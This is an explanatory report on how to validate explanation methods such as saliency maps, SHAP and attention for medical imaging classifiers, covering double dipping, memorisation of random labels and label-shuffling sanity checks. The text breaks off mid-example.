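# Retrospective and prospective validity of explanation methods in medical imaging

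## What do retrospective and prospective validity mean for an explanation?

A medical image classifier is a computer model that takes a scan and returns a score for a diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a score directly from those numbers. Explanation methods try to identify which parts of an image, or which measurements taken from it, a model relied on. The result is usually an attribution map, or heatmap, which scores each pixel or region by its influence on the model's output. Radiology researchers often use these methods but rarely check them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a guide for radiologists, cites a survey of 490 deep learning studies published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some explanation method, and one formally measured the quality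 of its explanations.

The lack of checking matters because a heatmap can look convincing even when the model has learned nothing about the disease. Researchers can produce such heatmaps deliberately by assigning diagnoses at random before training the model. So before anyone can call an explanation valid, they need to decide what claim they are drawing from it and which patients' data could disprove it.

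### A classifier for brain MRI

The running example is a model that separates people with Alzheimer's dementia from controls on brain MRI. Zhang and Tang (2026), in *RegionFM*, built several such models from an archive with one scan each from 552 patients and 552 controls, labelled "patient" or "control". They divided the participants into training, validation and test sets. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers so that its scores match the training labels more closely. The validation set helps the researchers decide when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end. It is held-out data, meaning that its cases play no part in training, feature selection or tuning.

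The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control. Random guessing gives 0.5. Zhang and Tang's best model averaged 0.938 on test scans over five random splits of the data. A high AUROC on the training scans would mean much less, because a flexible model can memorise those cases without learning anything that carries over to new people.

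### How the explanation methods work

Write f(x) for the model's "patient" score on a scan x, and xᵢ for the brightness of pixel i. The oldest of the methods in common use is the gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A neural network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear approximation will do, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient:

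importance of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A large value means that a tiny change in the pixel's brightness would shift the score a lot. It measures the score's sensitivity to the pixel, which is not the same as the pixel's contribution to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where the two differ, using a function with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone raised the score.

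Gradient times input is a small modification:

importance of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. The product is still zero in the flat example. In brain MRI, it can also understate the importance of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that widen in dementia. They are dark on the standard T1-weighted scan, so if black has the value zero, their pixels get scores near zero even when the model depends on them heavily.

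Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat regions. It starts from a baseline image x′, often all black, moves in a straight line to the real scan, and adds up the gradients on the way:

importance of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The result is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the score. In general, the pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. But the ventricle problem returns with a black baseline, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero for a dark pixel.

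Grad-CAM works on the inside of the network instead of on the pixels. A convolutional network, the standard design for images for most of the past decade, turns a scan into a stack of small internal images A₁, A₂ and so on, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each internal image a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the score over all its positions, and add them up:

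map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The cut-off at zero keeps only the evidence in favour of the diagnosis. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, whose images were only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied. Software stretches the result to the size of the scan, so Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs, and a blob over the hippocampus (a small structure that matters for memory) may also cover much of the area around it.

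Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position:

importance of region R = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of the correct breed fell sharply. The method is easy to understand, and it actually changes the input. However, *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes its weaknesses. The map changes with the size of the square. A single square cannot cover two distant regions that the model combines. And a brain with a grey block in it resembles nothing in the training set, so the score may drop because the block is unfamiliar, not because of what it hides.

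SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff fairly among players who contributed jointly. Here the players are input features and the payoff is the model's score. For M features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, s is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. In words, SHAP adds feature i to every possible combination of the others and averages the change. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that no other additive scheme meets three conditions that they consider desirable. One of them is that the contributions, plus a base value, add up exactly to the model's score.

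SHAP is especially common with radiomic features, which are numbers computed from an image region, such as its volume, mean brightness or texture. For a linear model with independent features the long sum collapses to

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Suppose such a model gives hippocampal volume a weight of −2 per millilitre, and the average volume is 3.0 ml. For a person with 2.5 ml, hippocampal volume contributes −2 × (2.5 − 3.0) = +1 towards "patient". Other feature importance scores measure accuracy instead of output. Each score is the drop in the number of correct answers when one feature's values are shuffled across the cases.

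Attention weights come from transformers, a newer network design that cuts an image into patches. At each layer, the weights set how much information each patch takes from every other patch. Displaying them as a heatmap takes no extra computation, and readers may take the heatmap to show which patches were important. A single layer's weights give only a partial view of how information flows through the network, so attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to get a fuller one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) calls this step empirically motivated but without theoretical justification. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared attention maps with other methods on four kinds of medical image and found that the maps' value was limited and depended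 on context. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested attention by covering chest X-rays patch by patch to see which patches changed a model's answer. In the base version of MedGemma, a medical model that answers questions about images, attention correlated slightly negatively (−0.098) with the effect of covering a patch. The correlation was slightly positive (+0.061) on a second dataset, which suggests that attention was close to useless as a guide to which patches affected the answer.

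### Two kinds of validity

A heatmap becomes a claim only when someone interprets it. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* treats an explanation as a combination of evidence from the model and a person's interpretation of that evidence. The coloured pixels are evidence, while "Patients differ from controls in the temporal lobe" is an interpretation that can be wrong even when every pixel value is right.

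The literature has no fixed terms for the main distinction in this report, so the definitions here are the report's own. Retrospective validity is how well an explanation accounts for the cases and labels used to produce it. Prospective validity is whether a claim drawn from an explanation, and fixed in advance, holds for cases that were not used to produce the explanation. A researcher who looks at 50 heatmaps and reports that they mostly highlight the temporal lobe may have described those 50 cases very well, but has not shown that the next 50 will look the same.

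A study can test a model fairly and still leave its explanation untested. In addition to their most accurate model, Zhang and Tang built a more transparent one that adds up separate contributions from up to 15 groups of brain regions. They ranked the groups by the average contribution among test patients minus the average among test controls. Lateral temporal cortex and the ventricles ranked highest. The model was not trained on the test participants, so its AUROC of 0.848 is a proper held-out result. But the ranking was calculated from those same participants, so it has not yet been tested as a claim about Alzheimer's patients in general.

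Zhang and Tang also ran the procedure on a second archive, OASIS-1, with 226 participants, and three groups (lateral temporal, parietal and frontal) made the top five in both archives. This is only mildly encouraging, because two random picks of five from the 14 groups that the archives share would have three or more in common about one time in five. They report no prediction made beforehand, either.

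In medicine, a retrospective study analyses scans that hospitals have already collected, and a prospective study enrols new patients. RegionFM is entirely retrospective in that sense. For the validity of an explanation, the distinction is instead whether the claim was made before or after anyone looked at the cases that test it. Suppose a team writes down that covering the ventricles will lower the model's score more than covering an equally large piece of cerebellum in at least 80% of patients. The team then opens a locked set of scans from 2015 that nobody on the project has used. This test is prospective, although the scans are old. A team that enrols new patients for a year, browses their heatmaps and writes up whatever pattern stands out has run a prospective study but produced a retrospective explanation.

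Locking a claim before seeing the answer therefore matters more than how recent the data are. Results from new patients may generalise better to current scanners and practice, but the recency of the data doesn't make up for someone adjusting the claim after seeing the answer.

### What an explanation can be about

Suppose a heatmap from the brain MRI model highlights the ventricles. A reader might conclude that the model's score depends on the ventricles, that ventricles differ between patients and controls, or that Alzheimer's disease enlarges them. The first claim is about the model's computation, the second is about the association between image and label, and the third is about biology. People switch between these claims within a single sentence, but each needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

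Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, use the Describe-Predict-Explain framework, which they take from the statistician Shmueli. In this framework, describing means summarising patterns in the data at hand, predicting means giving accurate results for future patients, and explaining means identifying causes and effects. Carriero and colleagues argue that explanation methods, despite their name, belong under "describe". A model is trained to match recorded outcomes, which it can do without any information about causes, so an account of how it works describes patterns in its development data.

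| Claim about | Example from the brain MRI model | Place in the framework | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's computation | Covering the ventricles lowers this model's score | Describe | A faithful explanation |
| The association between image and label | Ventricle size helps to tell new patients from controls | Describe for the development data, predict for new patients | Success on held-out cases, with a test of that feature |
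| The biology | Alzheimer's disease enlarges the ventricles | Explain | An experiment, or observational data with defensible causal assumptions |

Carriero and colleagues support their argument with a simulation in which they set the causes themselves, so they knew the right answers. They generated 20,000 artificial hospital patients, trained a model to diagnose kidney disease, and obtained an AUROC of 0.80 on 100,000 further simulated patients. Then they computed SHAP values. Insulin prescription was the strongest predictor, although it had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both insulin prescription and kidney disease, and the model had no diabetes variable. Age appeared to lower the risk of kidney disease when it actually raised it, because the data included only hospital patients. Old age and kidney disease both put people in hospital, so among hospital patients,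 the younger ones were more likely to have kidney disease. Smoking, a real cause, ranked last because it acted through high blood pressure, which was already in the model.

SHAP's output here was a reasonable account of the model and of hospital patients. The example is more troubling because the age pattern is real within that population, so a prediction that older hospital patients will have less kidney disease would pass a test on new hospital patients. Prospective validity can establish an association but not that the association is causal, and a doctor who stopped insulin because of the SHAP ranking would harm people.

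The regions that a map leaves unmarked can also mislead. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that a classifier for Alzheimer's disease may need only a few regions, for instance in the medial temporal lobe, to reach its best performance. Other regions may be just as diseased, but the model ignores them because they add nothing to its accuracy. Zhang and Tang are careful about the opposite case, regions that the model does use. Their model drew on white matter and, in OASIS-1, on the cerebellum, and they say that the contributions of white matter do not establish any particular biological process. White matter damage can come from ageing or from disease of the blood vessels.

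### A faithful explanation of noise

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, whether or not the model is right. Plausibility is how well the explanation fits what a clinician expects to see. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, rightly scores the two separately, because a faithful method should produce an implausible explanation when the model relies on a shortcut, such as a scanner mark that happens to go with the diagnosis.

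An explanation can faithfully describe a model that gives the wrong diagnosis, so faithfulness alone is not enough to validate it. Gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SHAP are all computed from the model f and the scan x, some with a baseline or a set of reference cases as well. None of their formulas includes the patient's true diagnosis. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is relative to the learned model and not to the task, so it applies to a poor classifier as much as to a good one. Their breast MRI model classified only 57% of test cases correctly, among three categories, and they could still compare how faithfully seven methods described it.

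If "patient" and "control" labels are assigned to the brain scans by coin toss, a model retrained on them will still fit them if it is flexible enough. In *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026), error on the training scans kept falling even after the researchers shuffled the scores, while error on new people drifted towards chance. Every explanation formula still works on such a model. Integrated gradients still add up to the change in the model's score, and SHAP values still add up to the score. If the coin happened to give more "patient" labels to people with small hippocampi, a linear model might well end up with the weight of −2 from the earlier example. The person with 2.5 ml would again get a contribution of +1, which would be exactly right about the model but carry no information about dementia.

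An importance score based on accuracy uses the labels, but it must be computed on held-out cases before it can be evidence about the disease. A model that has memorised random labels is accurate on its training cases, and scrambling a feature it relied on will lower that accuracy, so the feature scores as important even though the labels are random.

Making a prediction in advance is also not enough if the prediction is only about the model. "Covering the hippocampus will lower this model's score" may hold on a thousand new scans for the coin-toss model, because the model applies the same fixed weights to every scan. The claim then has prospective validity, but only as a claim about the model's computation. A prediction about the disease has to involve the true diagnoses of new people.

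A map that highlights the hippocampus, where Alzheimer's disease is known to do damage, can be evidence that the model learned a real signal, because a model trained on noise could have put its weight anywhere. But it is evidence only to the extent that models with a real signal produce such maps more often than models without one. Nobody can judge that from the map itself, however faithful it is. Bright edges and large structures may attract high scores whatever the labels were, in which case a model trained on noise would highlight familiar anatomy too. Testing for this requires a comparison with models trained on shuffled labels.

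## Why do image features look important when labels are random?

The effect of random labels is easiest to calculate for radiomic features. Suppose a team has CT scans of lung nodules from 100 patients and computes 1,000 features from each scan. For simplicity, assume the features are independent of one another. The team ignores the real diagnoses and labels each patient by coin toss, "malignant" for heads and "benign" for tails. The labels have no real connection with any feature, but a standard analysis will still find dozens of features that seem to be associated with them.

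### A hundred patients and a thousand features

The team starts by calculating the correlation r between each feature and the label. The true correlation is zero. In a sample of n patients, chance scatters r around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.1 for 100 patients. The usual test gives p < 0.05 when r lies beyond ±0.197, and each feature has a 5% chance of landing there. So the expected number of "significant" features is

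1,000 × 0.05 = 50

The actual count depends on the coin tosses and will usually fall between 36 and 64.

The strongest of 1,000 chance correlations is typically near one third, a little over three standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0007. If the feature's values follow a bell curve in each group, this feature alone separates "malignant" from "benign" with an AUROC of about 0.69. The team can raise the AUROC to about 0.99 by putting the 50 significant features on the same scale, flipping the sign of those with negative correlations, and adding them up.

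If the team labels 100 new patients by coin toss, every feature, including the one that ranked first, has an expected correlation of zero with the new labels. The expected AUROC of the combined score is 0.5. Two or three of the 50 features will probably reach p < 0.05 again, but each has an even chance of pointing in the opposite direction. The statement "These 50 features differ between the groups" had retrospective validity because it was true of the first 100 patients, but it had no prospective validity.

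These proportions are common in radiomics. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) collected ten public datasets, nine of which had more features than patients. One set of prostate MRI scans had 100 patients and 7,105 features, so random labels would make about 355 features look significant. According to *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025), rare diseases, privacy rules and the labour of outlining each tumour keep patient numbers low, while feature counts are high because software applies several filters to each image and recomputes the same features after each one.

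Filtered copies of one feature are not independent, so their false findings come in clusters. The expected number is still 5% of the total, but some rounds of coin tosses produce very few false findings and others far more than 50. A dozen texture features that agree may look like corroboration when they all reflect the same chance association.

Several image features can also carry the same real signal. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* describes a reanalysis of a well-known lung cancer model. Tumour volume alone predicted as well as the whole model, and three of the model's four features were closely correlated with volume. The review also cites 23 models for predicting how radiation affects brain function, no two of which used exactly the same features. Chance selection would produce that kind of disagreement, but so would models choosing different features that carry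 the same real signal.

A standard defence against the 50 false findings is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. A feature then needs a correlation of about 0.39 to pass, and in 95% of rounds none will. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) tried the correction in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, using simulated data with two predictive features and up to 998 noise features. Their test always found the two predictive features. As they added noise features, the number that also passed grew considerably without the correction but only modestly with it.

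### Double dipping

Another reason for the AUROC of 0.99 is that the team used the same patients to choose the features and to measure how well they worked. A stricter threshold would not have removed this problem. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this reuse of data circular analysis, or "double dipping". By its definition, an analysis is circular only if the selection can influence the result even when there is no real effect. Choosing the hippocampus from an anatomical atlas is not circular, because that choice does not depend on the noise in these particular scans.

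They demonstrated the problem with functional MRI, which records activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Participants looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, which looks like a proper held-out test. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy.

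The same procedure was equally accurate on randomly generated numbers. Voxel selection had favoured voxels whose noise happened to agree between the odd and even runs, so the test runs were no longer independent. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had produced one false finding and exaggerated a real one, and the two could not be told apart from the original results.

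Rigorous selection does not prevent this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with full correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside it. The difference was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a valid test would give about 5. Some voxels at the edge of the region were selected only because noise raised their response to A.

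*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) found the same error behind a series of striking results, including correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. These were suspicious because measurement noise limits how high a correlation can go. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a scan 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations and received answers about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

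Vul and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. With 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to reach p < 0.01, so the selected voxels were bound to have high correlations, and they produced a tidy scatterplot. As an example for readers outside the field, Vul and colleagues searched 3,315 stocks for ones that correlated with the temperature on Adak Island in Alaska. The set they picked had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature over ten trading days.

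Yarkoni (2009) agreed that many published correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. Suppose we add one real feature to the coin-toss example, and its true correlation with the diagnosis is 0.2. In 100 patients, it can pass the Bonferroni threshold only if its observed correlation reaches 0.39, nearly double the true value. A stricter threshold lets fewer false findings through but exaggerates the true ones more. Larger samples reduce the exaggeration, and measuring the effect again in new patients removes it.

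Neuroimaging researchers argued about which studies the problem affected and how badly, but few disputed the basic mechanism. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had checked all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them, though they did not think all of these papers' main claims were wrong. Discover Magazine's *Voodoo Neuroscience Revisited* describes an earlier case, in which critics took a published analysis that had found stable preferences in face-selective voxels and applied it to voxels from the nasal cavity. The analysis found stable preferences there too, and the original researchers admitted that some of their conclusions had been wrong.

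The debate produced simple remedies. Researchers can choose voxels using one half of the data and measure the effect in the other, define regions by anatomy, or analyse the whole brain without selecting any part of it. Later studies follow this advice. *Brain networks underlying the processing of sound symbolism related to softness perception* took its brain locations from an earlier dataset, and *Neurodiversity in the brain* (2026) defined regions in one scanning run and measured responses in another.

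Researchers do not always follow good practice, however. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first. Rubinov (2023) estimates in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that a related error, presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery, has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks.

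Explanations of image classifiers make double dipping easy. A team might train a model on 100 patients, take the ten features with the highest SHAP values, and then use box plots and p-values to show that these features differ between the groups in the same 100 patients. Or it might average the heatmaps of Alzheimer's patients, outline the brightest region, and compare its volume between the same patients and controls. Neither the box plots nor the volumes independently confirm the explanation, because the model used the same patients' labels to find those features and regions. Choosing features before cross-validation is also double dipping, and it raised the AUROC by up to 0.15 in Demircioğlu's datasets.

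### A linear model can fit any labels

Dropping the selection step and giving all 1,000 features to a model does not help. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a model's weights are a continuous form of selection, since a feature with a weight near zero is practically excluded. A linear model with d features computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and calls a patient "malignant" if the score is above zero. With a single feature, some threshold will always separate two patients. With two features, each patient is a point on a sheet of paper, and a straight line can separate any one of three points from the other two unless all three lie on one line. With three features, a flat plane can split four points in any way.

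More generally, a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling, provided that the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Noisy continuous measurements almost always meet this condition. The model has d + 1 adjustable numbers: d weights and the offset b. Requiring a score of +1 for each "malignant" patient and −1 for each "benign" one gives one equation per patient. If there are no more equations than adjustable numbers, general position guarantees a solution, whatever the labels are.

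Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out what happens with more points than that. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof of the count, which builds up the set of points one at a time. Orhan's version is for boundaries through the origin, and the offset b acts as one extra dimension. With the offset included, the number of labellings of n points that a flat boundary can separate is

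2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings. For four patients and two features the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail are those that give opposite corners the same label.

With 99 features, a linear model can separate 100 patients under every possible labelling, and with 49 features it can do so for exactly half of the labellings. The coin-toss team has 1,000 features. A brain MRI has more than a million voxels, so even a linear model on the raw voxels could fit any assignment of "patient" and "control" to the 1,104 people in Zhang and Tang's archive.

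Cover's count applies exactly here, because it treats all labellings as equally likely and coin tosses make them so. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an article on pattern recognition, objects that real labellings are not equally likely. This is a fair objection to using the theorem to predict how well a classifier will do on a real disease. But even with real labels, perfect separation of 100 patients by 1,000 features is no evidence that the groups differ, because the model would have separated them perfectly with any labels.

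The fitted model's weights also rank the features. With 1,000 features and 100 patients, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and training methods tend to find small ones. For independent features on the same scale, the smallest weights that fit are roughly proportional to each feature's chance correlation with the labels. The features at the top of the correlation table will therefore mostly rank highest in the model too. The team may find this agreement reassuring, but both rankings come from the same random labels.

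### Importance scores of an overfitted model

SHAP values and their base value add up to the model's score. This model gives every training patient a score of +1 or −1, as extreme as if the labels were real, so the SHAP values are large. The features that receive them are noise because the model had nothing else to fit.

SHAP values stay about as large in new patients as in old ones, because the weights are fixed and the features vary about as much in both groups. However, the contributions are no longer related to the labels. A team that computes SHAP on held-out patients without comparing the predictions with the labels will therefore see nothing wrong.

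Tree importances have a similar problem. A decision tree splits patients into two groups by a threshold on one feature, then splits those groups again, and so on. A common importance score measures how much each feature's splits reduce the mixture of labels in the groups. If the tree keeps splitting until every final group contains only one label, the scores add up to the entire mixture present at the start. With 50 patients in each class, that total is the same for random labels as for real diagnoses. Many programs then rescale the scores to sum to 1, so the scores cannot show whether the features contained any signal.

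Molnar and colleagues tested two importance measures, SHAP and permutation importance, on simulated noise instead of scans. They generated 20 independent features and a target unrelated to any of them, then trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, with its default settings. The best possible model would have ignored the features and always predicted the average. XGBoost overfitted instead, and SHAP assigned clear importance to several features. Permutation importance, which measures how accuracy changes when one feature is shuffled, showed all 20 features to be irrelevant on test data.

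Neither score was wrong. SHAP correctly showed which features the model used, and permutation importance correctly showed that using them did not help with new cases. For the coin-toss model, the common scores would come out like this:

| Importance score | What it measures | On the training patients | On new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of SHAP values | How much the feature moves the model's score | Large | About as large |
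| Tree importance | How much the feature helped to sort the training labels | Large | Not normally computed |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy depends on the feature | Can be large | Around zero |

Importance scores are more informative when some features do carry a signal. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on artificial data with three informative features and three random ones. SHAP and two other methods all gave the informative features more importance, but the random features did not score zero. In an earlier experiment, SHAP had given exactly zero to features that the model did not use, so the forest had evidently used the random ones. In a real study, nobody knows which features are random, and some feature will rank first even if none of them carries a signal.

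Molnar and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions about the world from a model that generalises badly, because "an interpretation can only be as good as its underlying model". They illustrate this with simulated data in which they knew the true effect of each of three features. A random forest had low error on its training data but much higher error on test data, and its curves for the features' effects were jagged where the true curves were smooth. A linear model was too simple, so it had high error on both sets and missed the curved effects. A support vector machine had low error on both sets, and its curves were the closest to the true ones.

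Researchers should check how well a model performs on cases outside the training set before looking at any importance scores. Molnar and colleagues recommend repeated cross-validation when the sample is small, and nested cross-validation when researchers also use the data to tune the model. They also recommend starting with a simple model and accepting a more complex one only if it predicts clearly better.

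If the held-out AUROC is close to 0.5, the team has no reason to treat the model's importance ranking as evidence about lung cancer. An AUROC of 0.65 is harder to interpret. The model has probably learned something real, but it may also have memorised noise, and a single AUROC for the whole model cannot show which features reflect which. SHAP values are still useful for debugging such a model because they show what it learned, but they are not a list of biomarkers.

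## What do heatmaps show when a model is trained on shuffled labels?

A linear model can fit any set of labels once it has about as many features as there are patients. Neural networks for images can also fit any set of labels with ordinary training methods, and their heatmaps may still look reasonable. To test explanation methods, researchers train one network on the real labels and another on shuffled labels, then compare the heatmaps.

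### Deep networks memorise shuffled labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every training label with a random one. A version of the Inception network with 1.65 million adjustable numbers fitted 100% of the random training labels but classified only 9.78% of test images correctly, about the same as guessing. With the real labels, the same network also scored 100% in training but 85.75% on the test images, so training accuracy could not distinguish the two cases. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the training settings for the random labels in either experiment.

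Common protections against overfitting did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, Inception still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but an older network, AlexNet, no longer did.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d adjustable numbers can fit any labels for n images of d pixels. The network computes

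f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, a·x − bⱼ)

The d weights in a reduce each image to a single number, a·x. We can sort the images by that number and place each threshold bⱼ just below the number for image j. The first image then activates only the first term of the sum, the second image activates the first two, and so on. We can then choose w₁ to give the first image the desired score, w₂ to give the second image its desired score without changing the first, and continue through the last image. For the 100 patients and 1,000 features of the lung nodule example, this takes 1,200 parameters.

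A network that has memorised random labels has still learned something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the first layer's filters in such a network line up with the main patterns of variation in small image patches. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that when training includes data augmentation (random alterations of the images), networks fit the random labels only in their last layers, and the earlier layers learn useful features. An explanation that mostly reflects the early layers may therefore look much the same whether the labels were real or random.

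### The label-shuffling test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the comparison under the name "data randomization test". It has four steps:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images.
2. Train a network on the shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of them right. Its accuracy on test images stays at chance.
3. Compute heatmaps of the same test images for this network and for a network of the same design trained on the real labels.
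4. Measure how similar the two heatmaps of each image are.

Adebayo and colleagues explain the reasoning with a medical example. If someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanation does not change, it did not explain anything about the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

Researchers sometimes run this test on a network that hasn't memorised its random labels. *When Explanations Lie*, a 2026 teaching notebook on chest X-rays, reports a correlation of 0.03 between the gradient map of a properly trained network and that of a network trained on random labels. But the second network got 53.5% of its training labels right, so it had memorised almost nothing. The notebook acknowledges that this is not a full memorisation experiment.

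Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. For the digits, they found:

| Method | Heatmap after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially |
| SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the image) | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network) | Changed, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit |
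| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Many signs changed, but the digit was still clearly visible |

They warn that an analyst could mistake the last two kinds of map for legitimate explanations, even though the maps came from a network that could not recognise digits.

### Why the eye and the correlation can disagree

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They calculated it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. In a companion experiment that randomised the network's weights instead of the labels, the signed correlation for integrated gradients and gradient times input fell to zero almost immediately, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high and the object remained visible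 in the maps.

A simple calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a white digit covers a fifth of a black picture. Multiply every pixel by a random number, positive or negative, to make one map, and repeat with new random numbers to make another. The signed correlation between the two maps is zero on average. With absolute values, all the background pixels tie for last place in both maps and all the digit pixels rank above them. If the object covers a share p of the picture, the expected correlation in a large picture is

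(1 − p) / (1 − p + p²/3)

The value is 0.98 for the digit and 0.86 for a uniformly bright brain that fills half of a black image. The two maps share only the outline of the object.

People looking at a heatmap mainly notice where the colour is, which is closer to the absolute value. The sign still matters, because it separates evidence for "patient" from evidence for "control". Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that another group repeated the weight experiment with the signs kept, and integrated gradients passed. So whether integrated gradients passes depends on a display choice that many papers make without comment.

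### How the image gets into the map

For a linear model, the gradient at pixel i is just the weight wᵢ, whatever the image, so gradient times input gives wᵢxᵢ. Integrated gradients with a black baseline of zero gives the same result, because the gradient is constant along the whole path:

xᵢ × ∫₀¹ wᵢ dα = wᵢxᵢ

(Adebayo and colleagues print this with an extra factor of ½, apparently a slip, which would not affect the pattern.)

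If training on shuffled labels replaces the weights with noise, the gradient map becomes pure noise. Gradient times input and integrated gradients become noise multiplied by the image. Black pixels still score zero, so a brain MRI produces a speckled picture of a head. A different baseline for integrated gradients changes which parts show through, but some version of the image remains. DeepLIFT and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation both pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer. Adebayo and colleagues note that both methods are equivalent to gradient times input in some common networks, so they have the same problem there.

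Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the image, but edges get into its maps in another way. Most convolutional networks use units that output max(0, z), so a unit is off whenever z is negative. Take a network that reads a row of pixels, where each unit computes

z = −2 × left pixel + 1 × centre pixel + 2 × right pixel

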